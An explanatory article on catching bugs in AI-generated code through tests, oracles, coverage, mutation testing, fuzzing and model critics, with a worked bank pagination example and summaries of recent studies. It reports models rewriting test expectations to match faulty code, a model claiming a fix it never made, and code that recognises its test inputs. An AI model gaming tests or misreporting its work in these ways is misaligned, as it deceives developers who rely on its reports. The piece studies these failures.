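# Tests, static analysis, fuzzing and model critics for finding bugs in AI-generated code

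## What it means to catch a bug in generated code

Generated code is code that a language model writes, either in response to a single request or as an agent that edits files and runs commands on its own. Like code that people write, it contains bugs. Programmers look for them by running the code, searching its text for known kinds of error, or having another language model read it and report what looks wrong.

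Catching bugs in generated code has become more pressing because there is much more of it. By its own count, GitHub, the largest code host, found that agents started over 40% of pull requests on its service in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. (A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which colleagues can review before it is added.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized software company as AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests. The number of pull requests tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by only half, and the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%. Reverted changes did not become more common, but He and colleagues treat that as a coarse sign because many defects never lead to a revert.

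In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large software company. More of the developers reported an increase in subtly incorrect code changes than a decrease. In interviews, developers said these changes passed their tests but did damage elsewhere. The ways code can pass its tests and still be wrong depend on how "wrong" is defined.

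### A bug needs an intention

A bug is a difference between what a program does and what somebody intended it to do. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model for a function that removes duplicates from a list of integers. The model writes one that keeps a single copy of each number, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4]. But the user may have wanted to drop every number that occurs more than once, and expected [1, 3, 4]. Whether the function has a bug depends on which behavior the user intended, and the code alone can't show that.

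Whether a program's behaviour counts as a bug depends on its specification, a statement of what the program is supposed to do, which may be written down or only in someone's mind. Writing it down helps a great deal, but a written specification can still have gaps. Lahiri describes a formal specification that GPT-4 produced for a function that finds the common elements of two arrays. It required that every returned element occur in both arrays and that none be returned twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately tell whether a specification is right. This assumes a single user with a settled view. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that engineers may disagree about what behaviour is correct, then reasonably assumes agreement in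 order to proceed.

### One function, four flaws

Suppose a bank specifies a function that returns one page of an account's transactions, oldest first, together with the number of pages. Pages start at 1, and only the account's owner may read them. A model produces the following Python.

```python
import logging
import math

log = logging.getLogger("audit")

def list_transactions(db, user_id, account_no, page, size):
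    log.info("user %s lists transactions", user_id)
    source = "FROM transactions WHERE account_no = '" + account_no + "'"
    total = db.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) " + source).fetchone()[0]
    pages = math.ceil(total / size)
    offset = page * size
    rows = db.execute(
        "SELECT * " + source + " ORDER BY id LIMIT ? OFFSET ?",
        (size, offset),
    ).fetchall()
    return rows, pages
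```

It looks fine at a glance, and it runs. It also has four flaws.

The offset (the number of rows to skip) should be (page − 1) × size. For an account with 25 transactions and a page size of 10, the current code puts transactions 11 to 20 on page 1, 21 to 25 on page 2 and nothing on page 3. A customer who starts at page 1 never sees the oldest ten transactions.

The function is vulnerable to SQL injection because it pastes the account number directly into the text of an SQL database query. This is harmless for an ordinary account number, but if someone enters `x' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes true for every row in the table and the function returns other people's transactions.

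A page size of 0 makes the line that computes `pages` divide by zero, and the function crashes.

Finally, nothing in the function compares the user with the account's owner. The code logs who asked and then answers anyone.

### Where the verdict comes from

To catch any of these, a checker needs some way to tell right behaviour from wrong, which software testers call an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, is the standard survey from before language models wrote much code. It defines an oracle as a partial function from a sequence of inputs and observed responses to true or false. "Partial" means that the oracle gives no verdict for some sequences, which is the normal situation in practice.

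Running a program shows its output, but judging whether that output is correct takes knowledge from outside the run. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into an input, the program, the output and the oracle, which judges the output. Its example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Anyone can run the function on 1900 and see the answer "false", but they can only tell that "false" is right if they know the rule about years divisible by 100.

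Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by where that knowledge comes from. It may be a specification, a separate implementation of the same function, an earlier version of the program, the current code and its existing tests, a person's judgment, a language model's own knowledge, or general facts about software, such as that programs should not crash. They reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve language models and found that just over half reach a verdict with no specification at all. Such an oracle works on code that nobody has documented, but leaves its user with less to point to when a colleague disputes the verdict. (Their view that some of these sources deserve more trust than others is a conceptual argument; they did not measure error rates.)

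Expected results taken from the current code need the most care, because they can record a bug as correct behavior. For example, a tool might run `list_transactions` for page 1, get transactions 11 to 20 instead of 1 to 10, and store them as the expected result. The test will then pass until somebody fixes the offset bug, when it will fail.

The flaws in the example draw on quite different knowledge:

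- The skipped rows contradict a written sentence, "pages start at 1". So does the missing ownership check, though had the bank forgotten to write that sentence down, its staff would still call the result a bug.
- The pasted account number breaks a rule about programs in general: text from outside should never become part of a command. No sentence in this specification covers it.
- On a page size of 0 the specification is silent too, but there the crash gives the flaw away. Barr and colleagues call this kind of oracle implicit, because it needs neither a specification nor knowledge of the domain. It does not reveal what the function ought to do instead (refuse the request? fall back to a default size?), and someone at the bank has to decide.

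An oracle can miss a bug by accepting wrong behaviour, or raise a false alarm by rejecting correct behaviour. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. They note that, in general, no oracle can be both. Lahiri applies the same words to specifications the other way round, calling a specification sound if it rejects no valid program and complete if it rejects the invalid ones. The terms "missed bug" and "false alarm" avoid this ambiguity.

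### Four kinds of checker

Tests, static analysers, fuzzers and model critics differ at least as much in the oracle they rely on as in what they do with the code.

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expectation that a person or model wrote beforehand. It can check exactly what the specification requires, but only for the inputs its author thought of. Testers judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the program's statements or branches that the tests execute, or by its mutation score, the share of deliberately planted faults that they detect.

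A static analyser searches a program's code, without running it, for patterns that a fixed set of rules defines as dangerous, such as external input that flows into an SQL command. Those rules are its oracle, and the people who wrote them usually didn't know what this particular program is for.

Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and records every crash, hang or similar failure. It needs no specification because the implicit rule against crashing holds for nearly every input, as Barr and colleagues explain. However, fuzzing can miss silent faults, where the program returns a wrong answer without crashing, according to *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026).

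A model critic is a language model that reads code and reports flaws in it. Some critics see only the changed lines. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at OpenAI that can also open the rest of the codebase and execute code. A critic's oracle is its own inference about what the author wanted, based on the code, any instructions and its training. In principle, it could therefore object to all four flaws in `list_transactions`, but it could also object to something the bank wanted.

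### Counting hits and false alarms

Every checker makes mistakes, so comparisons between checkers rely on a few ratios. Recall is the share of real bugs that a checker reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are real bugs; the rest are false alarms. A checker with high recall can still have very low precision, and how low depends on how common bugs are in the code it examines.

If 100 of 1,000 changes contain a bug, a checker with 80% recall flags 80 of them. If it also flags 10% of the 900 clean changes, it produces 90 false reports, so 80 of its 170 reports are real, a precision of 47%. If only 20 of the 1,000 changes were buggy, the same checker would flag 16 of them along with 98 clean changes, and its precision would fall to 14%.

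| | 100 buggy changes in 1,000 | 20 buggy changes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy changes flagged (80%) | 80 | 16 |
| Buggy changes missed | 20 | 4 |
| Clean changes flagged (10%) | 90 | 98 |
| Precision | 47% | 14% |

The checker has not changed, yet six out of seven of its reports are now wrong. In general, if *b* is the share of changes that are buggy (the base rate), *r* the recall and *f* the share of clean changes that set off an alarm, then

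$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

When *b* is small, clean changes vastly outnumber buggy ones, so *f* largely determines what share of the checker's reports are real bugs. To get back to 47% in the right-hand column, the checker could raise only 18 false alarms on 980 clean changes, which would require cutting *f* from 10% to under 2%. As models write better code, an unchanged checker therefore becomes more annoying to use. Accuracy would hide this, because a checker that never reports anything is right about 980 of those 1,000 changes.

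A published precision therefore means little without the base rate. *SAFuzz* (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to choose which generated programs to fuzz. At one setting it flagged 90.2% of the buggy programs, and 85.7% of the programs it flagged were buggy. But six of the twelve prompt styles used to generate the programs deliberately invited flaws, and about 58% of the programs across all twelve were buggy. Together, these figures imply that the classifier flagged roughly 21% of the clean programs. If it flagged buggy and clean code at the same rates in 1,000 changes of which 100 were buggy, it would flag 90 buggy changes and about 190 clean ones, for a precision of 32%. I calculated the 21% and 32% from the published figures, assuming that the evaluation had the same mix of programs and that bugs in everyday changes are as easy to recognise as bugs in solutions to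 programming puzzles, which I would not expect to hold exactly.

Measuring recall requires a full list of the bugs, which nobody has for real code. Trębacz and colleagues measured their critic's recall on issues that people had already identified, and they acknowledge that such a set cannot show whether new findings are correct. If a critic reports a real bug that is missing from the list, it may even be counted as a false alarm. Studies also differ in what they count. One counts changes, and another counts individual comments. A change with three bugs and one correct comment looks like a success if the unit is the change, but mostly a failure if the unit is the bug.

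How many false alarms are tolerable depends on who has to deal with them. Trębacz and colleagues weigh the benefit of a correct comment against the effort of checking it and the harm of a wrong one. They gave up some recall for precision, reasoning that developers bypass a slow or noisy reviewer.

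## How tests find bugs, and why high coverage is not enough

A test needs a setup that puts the program into a known state, as well as an input and an oracle (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Based Test Generation*). The following test checks the bank's `list_transactions` function, which should return one page of an account's transactions, oldest first.

```python
def test_first_page():
    # setup: an account with transactions 1 to 25
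    db = make_db("A-1", ids=range(1, 26))
    # input and execution: page 1, ten per page
    rows, pages = list_transactions(db, "ana", "A-1", 1, 10)
    # oracle
    assert [row[0] for row in rows] == list(range(1, 11))
    assert pages == 3
```

The function wrongly skips the first ten rows and returns transactions 11 to 20, so the first `assert` line fails and the programmer learns of the bug. Assertions like this one are the usual form of an oracle in a test.

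Whoever wrote this test picked an input on which the function goes wrong and knew the correct answer for it. When models write tests, they often pick such an input but get the expected answer wrong.

Oracles can be too weak or too strict. Liang and colleagues give the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test that checks only whether the result is sorted can run every line of the function and still miss that it reorders the original. A test that accepts only one order among items with equal sort keys can reject a correct function if the requirement doesn't specify how to order ties. An assertion can also state a rule for all inputs instead of naming an exact value, as in property-based testing, a close relative of fuzzing.

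### Coverage and mutation score

The two usual kinds of coverage measure how much of the code a test suite (a set of tests) runs. Statement coverage is the share of statements that run at least once during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur, so an `if` counts fully only when its condition has been both true and false. The following function counts pages. In it, `//` divides and drops the remainder, and `%` gives the remainder.

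```python
def count_pages(total, size):
    pages = total // size
    if total % size > 0:
        pages = pages + 1
    return pages
```

A test that checks that `count_pages(25, 10)` returns 3 runs all four statements, so statement coverage is 100%. But the condition is never false, so branch coverage is 50%. Adding a test that checks that `count_pages(20, 10)` returns 2 raises branch coverage to 100%.

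Mutation testing is more demanding. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. These copies are mutants, and a test kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original program's. Some mutants behave like the original on every input. No test can kill these equivalent mutants, so they don't count:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{killed mutants}}{\text{all non-equivalent mutants}}$$

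Suppose the tool makes five mutants of `count_pages`.

| Change | Result for (25, 10) | Result for (20, 10) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original) | 3 | 2 | |
| `+ 1` becomes `- 1` | 1 | 2 | killed |
| `//` becomes `/` | 3.5 | 2.0 | killed |
| `> 0` becomes `>= 0` | 3 | 3 | killed |
| `> 0` becomes `> 1` | 3 | 2 | survives |
| `> 0` becomes `!= 0` | 3 | 2 | equivalent for any positive page size |

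The two tests kill three of the four mutants that count toward the score, for a mutation score of 75%. The surviving mutant goes wrong only when exactly one item is left over, so a third test with 21 items would kill it and raise the score to 100%. The suite would then be perfect by all three measures, but `count_pages` would still crash on a page size of 0.

All three measures are based on the existing program. A test with no assertions still counts as covering every line it runs. Mutation testing does require tests to detect changes, but those are changes from the program's current behavior, whether or not that behavior is correct. And if the programmer left something out, such as the ownership check in `list_transactions`, there is no code to cover or mutate.

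### Triggering a bug and detecting it

`list_transactions` contains no `if`, so any test that runs it to the end once gives 100% statement coverage. Whether the test finds the paging bug depends on its input and assertion.

| Account and call | The test asserts | Statement coverage | Triggers the bug | Detects the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty account, page 1 | no rows | 100% | no | no |
| 25 transactions, page 1 | 3 pages in total | 100% | yes | no |
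| 25 transactions, page 1 | transactions 11 to 20 | 100% | yes | no |
| 25 transactions, page 1 | transactions 1 to 10 | 100% | yes | yes |

A test triggers a bug if the faulty program's output differs from what a correct program would produce. It detects the bug if, in addition, its oracle rejects that output. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, turn these into rates. For a set *F* of faulty programs and a test suite *T*,

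$$\text{fault trigger rate} = \frac{|\{f \in F : \text{some test in } T \text{ triggers } f\}|}{|F|}$$

$$\text{fault detection rate} = \frac{|\{f \in F : \text{some test in } T \text{ detects } f\}|}{|F|}$$

The detection rate can never exceed the trigger rate. If it is much lower, the tests trigger many bugs that their oracles fail to detect.

### What happened with six thousand hard faults

Hamidi and colleagues studied whether coverage is still a useful guide when models write both the code and the tests. They used four sets of Python tasks (HumanEval+, MBPP, BigCodeBench and NaturalCodeBench) with a reference solution for every task. Five models (Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) each wrote ten programs per task from the original description and ten from a deliberately defective one, which might be ambiguous or incomplete. This produced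 233,300 programs.

A program counted as faulty if its output differed from the reference solution's on at least one test, including extra tests that a model wrote to expose such differences. Of the programs, 73,785 (32%) were faulty. Most of the faults were easy to trigger, with 43,272 programs failing more than a quarter of the tests. The researchers removed those programs, then kept only the remaining fault that was hardest to trigger for each model and task, which left 6,066 faults.

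For these hard faults, a model wrote a new pool of tests, about ten per fault. To simulate a tester who aims for coverage, the researchers picked tests from the pool at random, kept each one only if it raised coverage, and stopped when the kept tests covered as much as the whole pool. They did this 100 times per fault for each of the three coverage measures.

On average, the suites chosen for statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the hard faults, those chosen for branch coverage 38.9%, and those chosen for mutation score 32.2%. But each kind of suite detected only about 1–2% of the faults. Running the entire pool helped a little. It triggered between 32% and 62% of the faults and detected between 3% and 8%, depending on the task collection. The gap between triggering and detecting was largest for GPT-5-mini's faults on BigCodeBench, where the suites triggered over three quarters and detected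 at most 1%.

The choice of measure made little difference. Branch coverage came out slightly ahead on average in both triggering and detecting bugs, although the paper's abstract gives mutation testing a marginal lead. For the same number of tests, no measure did much better than picking tests at random.

The 1–2% figure certainly doesn't apply to all bugs in ordinary generated code, because the easy ones were gone before the experiment started. Selecting faults that few tests trigger also necessarily lowers the trigger rate. That selection does much less to explain why the suites detected only about one in twenty of the faults they triggered, and I would put more weight on this gap between triggering and detecting faults than on either rate alone.

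The functions were short and the models small, so larger codebases and stronger models could give different results. When a defective description is ambiguous, a program can also differ from the reference solution and still be a fair reading of the description, yet the experiment counts it as faulty. Hamidi and colleagues suggest that models make different kinds of mistakes from people, since tests that kill mutants are known to catch many human bugs but caught few of the models' bugs. They may be right, but they didn't run human-written bugs through the same procedure.

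### Tests that record the bug as correct

According to Hamidi and colleagues, the main cause is that when a model writes tests from faulty code, the tests tend to assert what the code does instead of what it should do.

A model writing a test for `list_transactions` can get the wrong expected value just by reading the line `offset = page * size`. It can also write a correct test and then change it to a wrong one. Suppose the test first expects transactions 1 to 10 on page 1. The test fails, the test-generation tool sends the error message back to the model, and the model changes the expected value to transactions 11 to 20. The test now passes with 100% coverage, and the tool accepts it.

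Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects, and planted faults in the changed code by mutation. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model-written test could detect. For each fault, they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code, the faulty new code and the diff, and had it write a test. The model had up to six turns to make the test pass and cover the changed lines. They then ran every test on both the faulty and the correct code.

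| Kind of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | Share of tests, by project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.4–4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 8.4–16.9% |
| Weak | passes | passes | 41.4–69.5% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9–37.0% |

In every project, tests that enforced the fault outnumbered those that revealed it, by a factor of 3.5 to 6.5. In one SciPy example, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error. The model wrote a test asserting that this call should raise an error.

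Even the small share of tests that reveal faults overstates how well the usual tools do, because Charoosaei and colleagues kept and counted tests that still failed after six turns, whereas existing generators discard them. A tool that accepts only passing tests cannot report a bug in the code it is testing, however good its model is. Passing tests can still warn of later changes in behaviour, but they do this well only if the behaviour was right to begin with.

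When the researchers carried the bad tests forward through each project's later pull requests, 83–91% still accepted their fault at the end. The developers' own tests later exposed the fault in 36% of cases in SciPy, but in only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. The faults were artificial, each a single changed operator, constant or return value, and a model may find real mistakes easier or harder to recognise. But Charoosaei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on short functions in which writing the tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults detected from 25% to about 14%.

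### Writing the expected result from the description

If the code misleads the model, one remedy is to hide the code. Hamidi and colleagues took the tests that triggered a fault, removed their assertions and kept the inputs. They then asked a model to write new assertions from the task description alone. If a new test crashed, the model received the error and could try again, up to five times.

The paper reports an average improvement of "around 6.6%", meaning percentage points. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and task collection, the detection rate for suites chosen by mutation score rose from 1.8% to 8.5%, a nearly fivefold increase. In the best case it rose from 1% to 28.6%, and in one case it fell from 2.7% to zero.

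Oddly, the suites chosen for statement and branch coverage did not improve at all. The paper attributes this to the new assertions leaving the inputs unchanged. But the inputs for the mutation suites were unchanged too, and detection depends on the assertions, which the researchers replaced. The gain is best treated as tentative until someone explains the discrepancy.

*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma, 2026) offers some support from a pilot on ten real bugs in a Java library. Five models wrote oracles from plain-language requirements without access to the code, and these oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program under test. However, Ma wrote the requirements by comparing the buggy code with the fixed code, so each one described precisely the behaviour that had gone wrong, which real specifications seldom do.

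The source of the description also matters. Liang and colleagues point out that documentation a model wrote by reading a function's code still derives from that code. Suppose a model documents `list_transactions` with the sentence "page 0 is the first page". A second model that reads only this sentence will write tests that accept the bug, so hiding the code from it doesn't help.

In the experiment by Hamidi and colleagues, detection never rose above about 30%, even with the right description and an input known to trigger the fault. This may be partly because the model has to work out the correct output itself. It is easy to see from the bank's specification that page 1 should hold transactions 1 to 10, but the exact output of a long calculation is much harder to work out from a sentence describing it.

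### When the model already has the fix

Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report a much better result for model-written tests in *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*. They took 29 real bugs from BugsInPy, a collection of past bugs in open-source Python projects, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a test for each. A test counted as detecting the bug if it failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one. The model's tests detected 20 of the 29 bugs (69%), while the projects' existing human-written tests detected 5 (17%).

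The models in the two experiments had very different information, so this result does not contradict the 1–2% in the other experiment. Vathana and colleagues gave Gemini information about the bug, including its description and the patch that fixed it. The patch shows which lines were wrong and what the right behaviour is, so it helps with both the input and the oracle. In the experiment by Hamidi and colleagues, the model had to write its tests from the faulty code with no indication that it was wrong.

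The human tests had been written before the bug was known or independently of it. They were also at a disadvantage because a bug that the existing tests caught would rarely survive long enough to enter such a collection. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a fair comparison between people and models, and that a fair one would give human testers the same patch and description. The result does support having a model write a test when a developer fixes a bug, to guard against its return, although even with the patch and description the model missed 9 of the 29. The 69% is little evidence of how well models would find bugs in newly generated code, where there are no known bugs and no patch to work from.

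The two experiments gave consistent results on coverage. Across the 52 tasks that Vathana and colleagues examined (the 29 bugs and 23 other functions), human tests reached 84.8% line coverage and 75.2% branch coverage, while the model's tests reached 88.5% and 82.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the detection rates on the 29 bugs differed by a factor of four.

### False alarms from tests

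A failing test does not always mean that the code is wrong. Flaky tests pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed the code. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) studied such tests in four database systems: SAP HANA, MySQL, SQLite and DuckDB. They asked GPT-4o and Mistral Large, two models from 2024, to extend the existing test files, and ran each new test 30 times.

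Flaky tests were rare, at most 0.71% of the generated tests that passed. Thirty runs can miss tests that fail only occasionally, so the true share may be higher. The most common cause, behind 72 of the 115 flaky tests, was relying on an order that isn't guaranteed. A database may return rows in any order unless the query specifies one, so a test that expects a fixed order sometimes fails even when the code is correct. Models also copied flakiness from existing tests. When the researchers added an assertion to those tests that failed at random half the time, the models copied it into two thirds of the new tests for SAP HANA and half of those for MySQL.

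Even a small share of flaky tests can hold up many changes, because a single failure is enough to hold up a change. Suppose 15 of a project's 5,000 tests (0.3%) are flaky, and each of the 15 fails in one run out of twenty. If they fail independently, at least one will fail in 54% of all runs. According to Berndt and colleagues, Google reported that flaky tests caused 3.5% of its automated test runs to fail. Developers who see too many of these failures start to ignore failures caused by real bugs.

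Tests with a wrong expected value are a bigger problem for generated suites. In the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, 16–37% of the tests failed on both the faulty and the correct code. Only about 5% of these could not be loaded; the rest ran and failed, just as a test that has found a bug would. If a developer had treated every failing test as a bug report, only 11–14% of the reports would have been right, even though every program in the experiment contained a fault. The model had spent up to six turns trying to make each test pass, which probably removed some correct tests, so a different procedure might do better. Still, with this many false reports, it is understandable that tools discard failing tests, even though this also discards the ones that found bugs.

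A test can fail because the program has a bug or because the test itself is wrong, and it is hard to tell which without a correct version of the program to compare against. Yang and colleagues found that on average 21% of the tests from ChatUniTest, a model-based test generator, were invalid, meaning that the expected output did not match the actual output. A correct test that exposes a bug also fits that definition.

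Sometimes the expected value is a guess about the specification. One test that Gemini wrote for Vathana and colleagues checked how youtube-dl, a video downloader, reads times in subtitle files. It expected ".5s" to mean half a second. The justification, given in a comment, was that people commonly write decimals this way and that it "could be" valid in the subtitle format. If the format allows it, the test has found a bug, but if not, a developer who makes the test pass will break working code.

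### Benchmarks with faulty tests

Coding benchmarks, which developers use to compare models, also rely on tests to decide whether a program is correct. People used to worry that these tests were too weak. In 2023 Liu, Xia and colleagues created EvalPlus, which added many tests to the HumanEval and MBPP collections because the original tests let wrong programs pass. This work produced HumanEval+, one of the four collections that Hamidi and colleagues used.

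More recent audits have also found the opposite fault. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a report of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write its own fix. The fix succeeds if it passes tests that the model can't see, taken mostly from the developers' original fix. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

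OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems:

- For 35.5%, the tests demanded details of one particular implementation. One of them imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned. A correct fix that used any other name failed at once.
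- For 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description had not asked for. In one case the original fix had dealt with three separate issues in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. The audit focused on problems that a good model kept failing, which are more likely to have unfair tests, so the rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark. OpenAI found flaws in 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 were flawed, and the true share depends on the 362 it did not audit. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail them, but anyone can check the public examples.

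OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. After a review by AI agents, a researcher made the final decision that 200 tasks were broken (27.4% of the 731). Software engineers who separately reviewed the flagged tasks put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

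As in the older benchmark, some tests rejected correct solutions. Others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the most common issue for 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. OpenAI attributes much of the trouble to the fact that developers wrote the tests to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution to the same problem.

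Frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on these tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so broken tasks that models passed must make up at least a tenth of the total. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests didn't catch. In others, the model may have guessed a requirement missing from the description or remembered it from training.

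## Flaws that a passing test suite does not show

A test suite can pass on bad code even if every assertion in it is correct. Some flaws are in behaviour that no test covers, and others never show in the program's output. The table groups these flaws by the reason the tests pass.

| Why the tests pass | Example | Could a better test catch the flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| No test states the requirement | Any user can read another user's data | Yes, once somebody states the rule |
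| The failing state is hard to produce | A mistake in code that runs only when memory runs out, or only when two threads collide | Usually for errors that a test can force; collisions mostly by luck |
| The harm appears only at scale | One request for ten million rows | Yes, once somebody sets a limit |
| The output is right, but the code is insecure or hard to maintain | A password check whose speed gives away who has an account | Often for security, if the tester knows the attack; rarely for maintainability |
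| The code fits only the visible tests | A function that recognises the inputs of its tests | Yes, with inputs the model has not seen |

### Requirements that no test states

A test suite can pass even if the model never made the requested change. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) selected 212 small past changes to eight open-source C projects, including the video library FFmpeg. Of these, 187 were bug fixes, typically four lines long, and 25 were minor features. GPT-4o and two smaller models, Ministral 3 and Qwen3-Coder, each had one attempt at every change, given the old file, the function's name and the original developer's description of the change. The researchers ran the projects' own tests on the results where they could. Two PhD students then independently inspected every patch, comparing it with the developer's version and tracing inputs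 that set off the bug.

GPT-4o's patches passed 124 of 143 test runs (87%), but the inspectors judged only 69 of its 212 patches correct (33%). These percentages cover different sets of patches, because one project had no tests and some patches did not compile. In FFmpeg, all 56 of GPT-4o's testable patches passed, but the inspectors accepted only 10 of its 75 patches, so at least 46 of the 56 were wrong. The same subtraction for all seven projects with tests implies that at least 56% of GPT-4o's passing patches were wrong.

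Developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, so the suite checks only what already worked. In 15 cases GPT-4o returned the code unchanged, and unchanged code passes the same tests as before. In one of these cases, the reply included a confident claim that the bug was fixed.

The models were old or small and could not run the tests or try again, so the 33% figure is weak evidence about current agents. But the tests have the same gap whichever model writes the patch. A developer can close it by writing a test that fails on the old code and checking that it passes on the new code.

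Unlike the requirement in that study, rules about who may see what are often not written down. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes a case from Home Assistant, a program that controls household devices. Its web interface offers an error log, which can contain sensitive data. The vulnerable version served this log as a plain file without checking that the visitor had logged in, so anyone on the network could read it. A test that requests the log and compares the text would pass despite the flaw. To catch it, somebody would have to think of adding a test, only a few lines long, that requests the log without logging in and fails unless the server refuses.

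Ownership checks get harder to apply consistently as programs grow, because a check that is easy to get right in one function tends to be missed in a few places when hundreds of entry points need it. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* reports a scan of 28 applications by Theori, a company that sells such scans. Agents running five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had built the applications, some from a specification, some from a casual request and some by rewriting old PHP code. Theori counted only the flaws it could confirm, 434 in total. Missing ownership checks made up 11% of the findings in the small applications but 28% in a rewritten content management system.

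The two percentages are shares of all findings, and the higher one comes from a single system. They show that the flaw accounts for a larger share of findings in large programs, not that it is more frequent per entry point. A test can cover such a rule systematically by calling every entry point as a user who owns nothing and expecting a refusal each time, though someone still has to list the pages that are meant to be public.

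### States that are hard to produce

Error-handling code runs only when something else has gone wrong, such as a full disk or a failed memory allocation. Ordinary tests rarely create these conditions.

One of the bugs that Chong and colleagues gave their models was in jansson, a JSON library. If jansson fails to add an entry to an object, it may free the memory holding the entry's name and then use the name in its error message. By then, the memory may contain something else. The fix is to write the message before freeing the memory. All three models failed to do this, although the instruction named the type of bug ("Fix a use after free").

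A test that only adds entries successfully never reaches these lines, and a coverage report shows that they did not run. A tester can then make the operation fail on purpose, for example by substituting a memory allocator that fails on command. Checking the error message may not be enough, because the released memory often still holds the old name, so the message looks right. The test also needs a tool that detects the illegal access.

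Interference between threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) is harder to test. Another bug in the study was in libhl, a library of data structures that several threads can share. A function that inserts an item into a list failed to release its claim on some memory when a neighbouring item was missing. It also failed to do so when the list no longer matched what the function had just read, which can happen when another thread changes the list at that moment. GPT-4o fixed the first leak but not the second.

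Suppose that such unlucky timing occurs in one call out of 100,000. A test that makes the call 1,000 times will then encounter it with a probability of

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 1\%$$

A bug that depends on thread timing and appears once in 100,000 calls would occur about 100 times a day in a service that makes ten million calls a day. Repeating a test raises the odds of triggering the bug only slowly, and a quiet test machine may produce the necessary timing less often than a busy server. To catch the bug reliably, a test has to control the order in which the threads run, which ordinary test tools don't do.

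### Harm that appears only at scale

The most common flaws in Theori's scan, at 21% of findings, let an outsider exhaust a system's resources. Some applications returned lists of unlimited length or accepted any number of requests from the same user. Others ran slow operations that blocked the whole program. According to Help Net Security, nearly every project had such flaws. Injection flaws like the one in `list_transactions` were rare, because the models used safe database queries without being told to.

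`list_transactions` also accepts any page size. Every call returns quickly on a test account with 25 transactions, but if an account has ten million, a caller can request all of them as a single page, and the function will load them into memory. A few such requests at the same time could bring down the server.

A test for this can request an enormous page on the small account and expect an error, so it doesn't need ten million rows. But the tester has to know the largest page size the bank wants to allow, which the bank's specification doesn't give. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that models struggle with these flaws because they require understanding the system's limits, such as how many requests per second it should handle. Often that number isn't in the code, so a model that writes tests from the code can't find it.

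Code that becomes too slow as data accumulates takes more work to test. Testers have to run a load test with realistic amounts of data and traffic, and decide how slow is too slow.

### Right output from insecure code

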